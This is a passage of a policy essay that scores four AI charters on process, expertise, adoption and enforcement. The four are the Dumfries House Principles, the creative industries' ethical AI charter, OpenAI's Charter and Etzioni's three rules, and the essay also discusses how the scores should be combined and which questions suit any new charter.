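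Hassabis praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to deeper questions about values. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles but drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to Thesis9, he told the BBC that recent cyber-attacks, and warnings that AI could soon undermine encryption, show that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also criticised governments for using incentives to attract AI companies while those companies warn about their own products.

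Russell's criticism isn't really about the wording. Even a much more precise text would leave the decision to follow it with the companies.

### The creative industries' charter

The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* deals with a smaller problem. A novelist who sends a manuscript to a publisher wants to know whether anyone there will put it into a chatbot.

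According to *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026), two British organisations, the Society of Authors and the Creators' Rights Alliance, created the charter with the Authors Guild in the United States and writers' organisations in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The charter appeared on 14 October 2026.

Signatories promise to train their staff, assess the risks of each use of generative AI, and publish a policy on when they use it. They also promise not to put existing or commissioned work into generative AI systems without the rightsholder's permission. These promises are far more specific than the Dumfries headings, though some are worded so that signatories can easily avoid them. Signatories must favour AI services with licensed training data only "where viable alternatives exist", and must disclose AI-generated content only when it forms a "material part" of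 a work. Other clauses, such as using AI "for good", are so vague that almost any signatory would pass an audit against them.

Albanese (2026), in *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*, describes the pledge as one for authors too, but the sign-up form is for organisations. Signatories still expect authors to disclose when AI has materially shaped their work, which gives authors something like a duty. If a publisher signs, a novelist who was never asked to sign may therefore face a question about AI use in her next contract.

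It therefore matters that authors' own organisations wrote the charter. Members can normally influence who runs such bodies, so the novelist had at least an indirect say if she belongs to one, though she may not. The announcement doesn't describe a public draft or answers to objections. The charter gets 1 for process.

The charter gets 2 for expertise. It is mostly about consent, credit and contracts, which the authors' organisations know well even though they aren't AI laboratories. They also have standing to speak for their members on these subjects. They have an obvious interest in protecting authors' income, but they state it openly, so readers can easily allow for it. They are less reliable on law. The charter's introduction refers to governments across the globe "still not committing to AI regulation", although the EU and California had both passed binding rules.

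#### The seven signatories

On the day of the launch, the charter's page listed seven signatories:

- the Society of Authors
- Alma Books
- the Australian Society of Authors
- the New Zealand Society of Authors
- Common Field
- Etched Tech
- the Writers' Union of Canada

Four of the seven had helped to create the charter, so only three names on the list are evidence of its appeal to others. The Authors Guild and the Creators' Rights Alliance also helped to create it but weren't on the list. Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin, who chairs the Society of Authors' board, said she would encourage all her publishers to sign. If large publishers sign, the charter will affect many more manuscripts.

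The sign-up form requires a person to confirm that she is her organisation's legal representative. The charter's issuers therefore know who agreed and on whose authority, which avoids the confusion over Dumfries. Signatures are still only endorsements, so the charter gets 1 for adoption.

The charter gets 0 for enforcement because its pledge and practical commitments don't provide for inspections, complaints or the removal of a signatory that breaks them. An outsider can check whether Alma Books has published a policy on its website, but not whether an editor has pasted a manuscript into a chatbot. This is the most debatable of the 16 scores, because the duty to publish a policy at least gives an author something to quote in a dispute with her publisher.

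The charter deals well with the danger that voluntary rules delay law. It states that truly ethical generative AI depends on regulation and offers its guidelines only "until then". Anna Ganley, the society's chief executive, also urged the British government to use its coming G20 presidency to show that it is willing to regulate.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory. The Charter describes how OpenAI will pursue artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Despite its title, it is mostly a commitment, since OpenAI doesn't ask anyone else to sign it.

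Four promises in OpenAI's charter matter most. OpenAI would use its influence to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and it would avoid uses that harm humanity or concentrate power unduly. It would owe its main duty to humanity. It would cooperate with other institutions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

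That last clause is unusual because OpenAI could lose nearly everything by keeping it. It is also very hard to apply, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, whether it was careful enough, and how likely it was to succeed, and each answer could save or end OpenAI's own business. At the September summit, according to Stan, Hassabis said that general intelligence was a few years away. If OpenAI came to believe that Google DeepMind would get there within two years, it could still avoid the clause by judging that its rival was not careful enough. OpenAI does not appear to have applied the clause to anyone.

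#### What OpenAI did afterwards

The Charter had some influence at first. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and announced that investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter ahead of their financial stake. In February of that year, it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over concerns about misuse, citing the Charter's statement that safety concerns would reduce what OpenAI published. It released the full model nine months later. OpenAI might have delayed GPT-2 anyway, but few issuers of AI principles can point to any product decision that cited those principles.

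OpenAI's later conduct is harder to reconcile with the Charter. In 2023 it withheld GPT-4's size and details of its training data, citing both competition and safety. The Charter had predicted less publishing for safety and security reasons, not competitive ones. It had also expressed concern about a race that would leave no time for safety precautions, and promised to help a careful rival. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework includes a clause on adjusting requirements when a rival is careless. This doesn't strictly contradict the promise, but it plainly shows that OpenAI expects to stay in the race.

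OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to protect the mission. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI later hired a law firm, which concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the board was enforcing the Charter, but it shows how hard it would have been for the board to do so against the wishes of staff and investors.

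In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the non-profit, allowed the change after OpenAI agreed to conditions on safety and governance.

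#### The company's view

OpenAI argues that these changes serve the mission. In December 2024 it said that it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. It had already written in the Charter that it expected the mission to require substantial resources. OpenAI also argues that a valuable stake lets the non-profit do more good than a poorer organisation could. At the launch of the Dumfries principles, Osborne said that developers have a duty to set their pace according to safety and to keep people in control.

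The argument about capital is reasonable, since a laboratory that can't afford to train leading models will have little influence over them. But it could justify almost any change that raises money. A reader needs to know which profitable steps OpenAI would refuse because of the Charter, and can't learn that from this argument.

OpenAI acknowledged feedback on the Charter from people inside and outside the organisation but published neither a draft for comment nor the feedback itself, so it gets 0 for process. This omission matters less when an organisation makes promises about its own conduct than when it addresses a charter to others. OpenAI gets 1 for expertise because it understood the technology well but had no standing to decide what benefits humanity. It gets 2 for adoption because of the 2019 agreements and the GPT-2 decision. It gets 1 for enforcement because the board and the attorneys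 general have real powers, but neither publishes regular checks of OpenAI's conduct against the Charter.

### Etzioni's three rules

Oren Etzioni proposed his rules in the New York Times in September 2017, while he ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk had just urged American governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Etzioni considered Musk's warnings alarmist and argued that slowing research would let countries such as China overtake the United States. He preferred to regulate what AI systems do and took Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as his starting point.

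His rules are short enough to give in full, in paraphrase:

1. An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
2. An AI system must make clear that it is not human.
3. An AI system may not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from its source.

The first rule is meant to stop people from using "my AI did it" as an excuse. If a self-driving taxi runs a red light, the company that operates it shouldn't escape a fine by blaming the software. The rule is harder to apply when a hospital buys a model from a developer and a nurse uses it, because any of the three could be the "operator" and different laws apply to each.

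Etzioni's third rule is less workable today. An AI assistant that reads a user's e-mail handles confidential information from the people who write to her. Under the rule, it would need each sender's approval before retaining a message, which would make it nearly useless. A narrower rule might still work.

Etzioni had no drafting committee and held no consultation, so his rules get 0 for process. However, he gave his reasons in full under his own name, and he offered the rules as a starting point for discussion rather than a finished code. The rules get 1 for expertise, because he knew a lot about AI but two of the three are mainly about law and privacy.

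Adoption is hard to measure because later laws resemble the second rule but may not derive from it. California passed a law in 2018 against using undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes, and the EU's AI Act also requires disclosure. But the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh had proposed a similar rule before Etzioni, and legislators could easily have thought of it themselves. Scholars do cite Etzioni's article, so the rules get 1 for adoption. Etzioni wanted legislators to enforce the rules and had no way to check or punish anyone himself, so the rules get 0 for enforcement.

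### The scores side by side

The scores are the author's own judgement, not a measurement, and another reader could defend different ones.

| Document | Process | Expertise | Adoption | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles | 0: confidential talks | 1: leading developers, but with a stake in the limits | 1: public support, no confirmed signatures | 0: no checks or penalties |
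| Creative industries' charter | 1: authors' organisations wrote it | 2: knowledge and standing fit the subject | 1: seven signatories, four of them creators of the charter | 0: no inspections or sanctions |
| OpenAI Charter | 0: feedback, but no public draft | 1: technical knowledge, no standing for humanity | 2: written into agreements and cited in a release decision | 1: a board and state officials with some power |
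| Etzioni's rules | 0: one author | 1: knows AI, less so law | 1: citations | 0: none |

Someone who wants a single ranking has to decide how to combine the four scores. They could add them, count enforcement twice on the theory that promises mean little if nobody checks them, or use each document's lowest score so that a high score on one test can't make up for failure on another.

| Document | Sum (out of 8) | Enforcement doubled (out of 10) | Lowest score (out of 2) |
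|---|---|---|---|
| Creative industries' charter | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI Charter | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Dumfries House Principles | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Etzioni's rules | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the test scores are added together, the creative charter and OpenAI's charter tie. If the enforcement score counts double, OpenAI's charter leads alone. If each charter is rated by its lowest score, all four tie at zero, because each fails at least one test completely.

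The choice of 2 as the weight for enforcement is arbitrary, but any weight above 1 would give the same order. If *w* is the weight, the total is:

process + expertise + adoption + *w* × enforcement

OpenAI's total is then 3 + *w* and the creative charter's is 4, so OpenAI leads if enforcement counts for more than any other test and trails if it counts for less.

The individual scores matter more. If the creative charter scored 1 for enforcement because of its duty to publish a policy, its results under the three rules would be 5, 6 and 1, and it would come first under all of them. If OpenAI scored only 1 for adoption, because it might have delayed GPT-2 without the Charter and later removed the caps, it would come second when the scores are added and tie for first when enforcement is doubled. Because one debatable point can change the ranking, nobody should cite it in a press release.

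Principles launched at Buckingham Palace, with help from some of the world's richest companies, score the same as one man's newspaper article. This is partly because the scale is coarse. But the venue and guest list mostly affect how many people hear about the principles, which does not count towards any of the tests.

### Which rule fits which kind of text

Adding up points suits a text that only advises, because its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A hospital director who reads Etzioni's article can adopt the rule on disclosure and ignore the one on confidential information. She loses nothing by not having been consulted, and the lack of an inspector doesn't weaken his reasons. For a text that only advises, it would also be sensible to leave enforcement out of the score. The creative charter would then have 4 points, OpenAI's 3, and the other two documents 2 each.

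A text that claims to bind people who never agreed to it is best judged by its lowest score rather than its total. Suppose a group of famous scientists writes a rule for hospitals without consulting any, then presses insurers to refuse cover to hospitals that ignore it. The rule might score 2 each for expertise, adoption and enforcement and 0 for process, giving it a good total of 6. But a hospital director would still have had no say in a rule that could close her hospital. Strong enforcement makes that worse for her, so a high enforcement score shouldn't offset the 0 for process.

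Buchanan and Keohane think an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of their conditions. But they also require the continuing consent of democratic states, which a private group lacks, so it has less room to fail their other conditions.

The lowest-score rule is crude because it can't distinguish a charter that fails one test from one that fails all four. It works better as a minimum for binding charters than as a way to rank charters. None of the four charters meets that minimum, which would be a serious objection if any of them claimed authority over everybody.

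Giving the enforcement test double weight suits promises that an organisation makes about itself, as OpenAI did. The main doubt is whether the organisation will keep them when that becomes expensive, and the enforcement test addresses this more directly than the other tests do. Double weight also suits a publisher that has signed the creative charter, because it consented by signing.

The Dumfries principles could change from advice to a commitment without any change to their text. Their zero for enforcement is not a serious fault as long as companies and governments treat them as advice. But if a company tells legislators that it needs no new law because it follows the principles, it is presenting them as a commitment, and legislators should ask who has checked that it follows them.

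### Questions for any new charter

- Whom does the text address, and which of those people have agreed to it?
- What would somebody lose by refusing to follow it?
- Who could have deleted a sentence on the last day, and who paid for the work?
- Which serious objections did the drafters reject, and where are their reasons?
- Do the authors' knowledge and standing fit each clause, or only some of them?
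- Is there a dated list of signatories, and how many of them helped to write the text?
- Which clause would cost a signatory money, and has any signatory paid that cost?
- Who would notice a breach, and what could they do about it?
- Who may change the text, and will the old version stay online?
- Could a lobbyist cite it against a law, and what have its authors done to prevent that?
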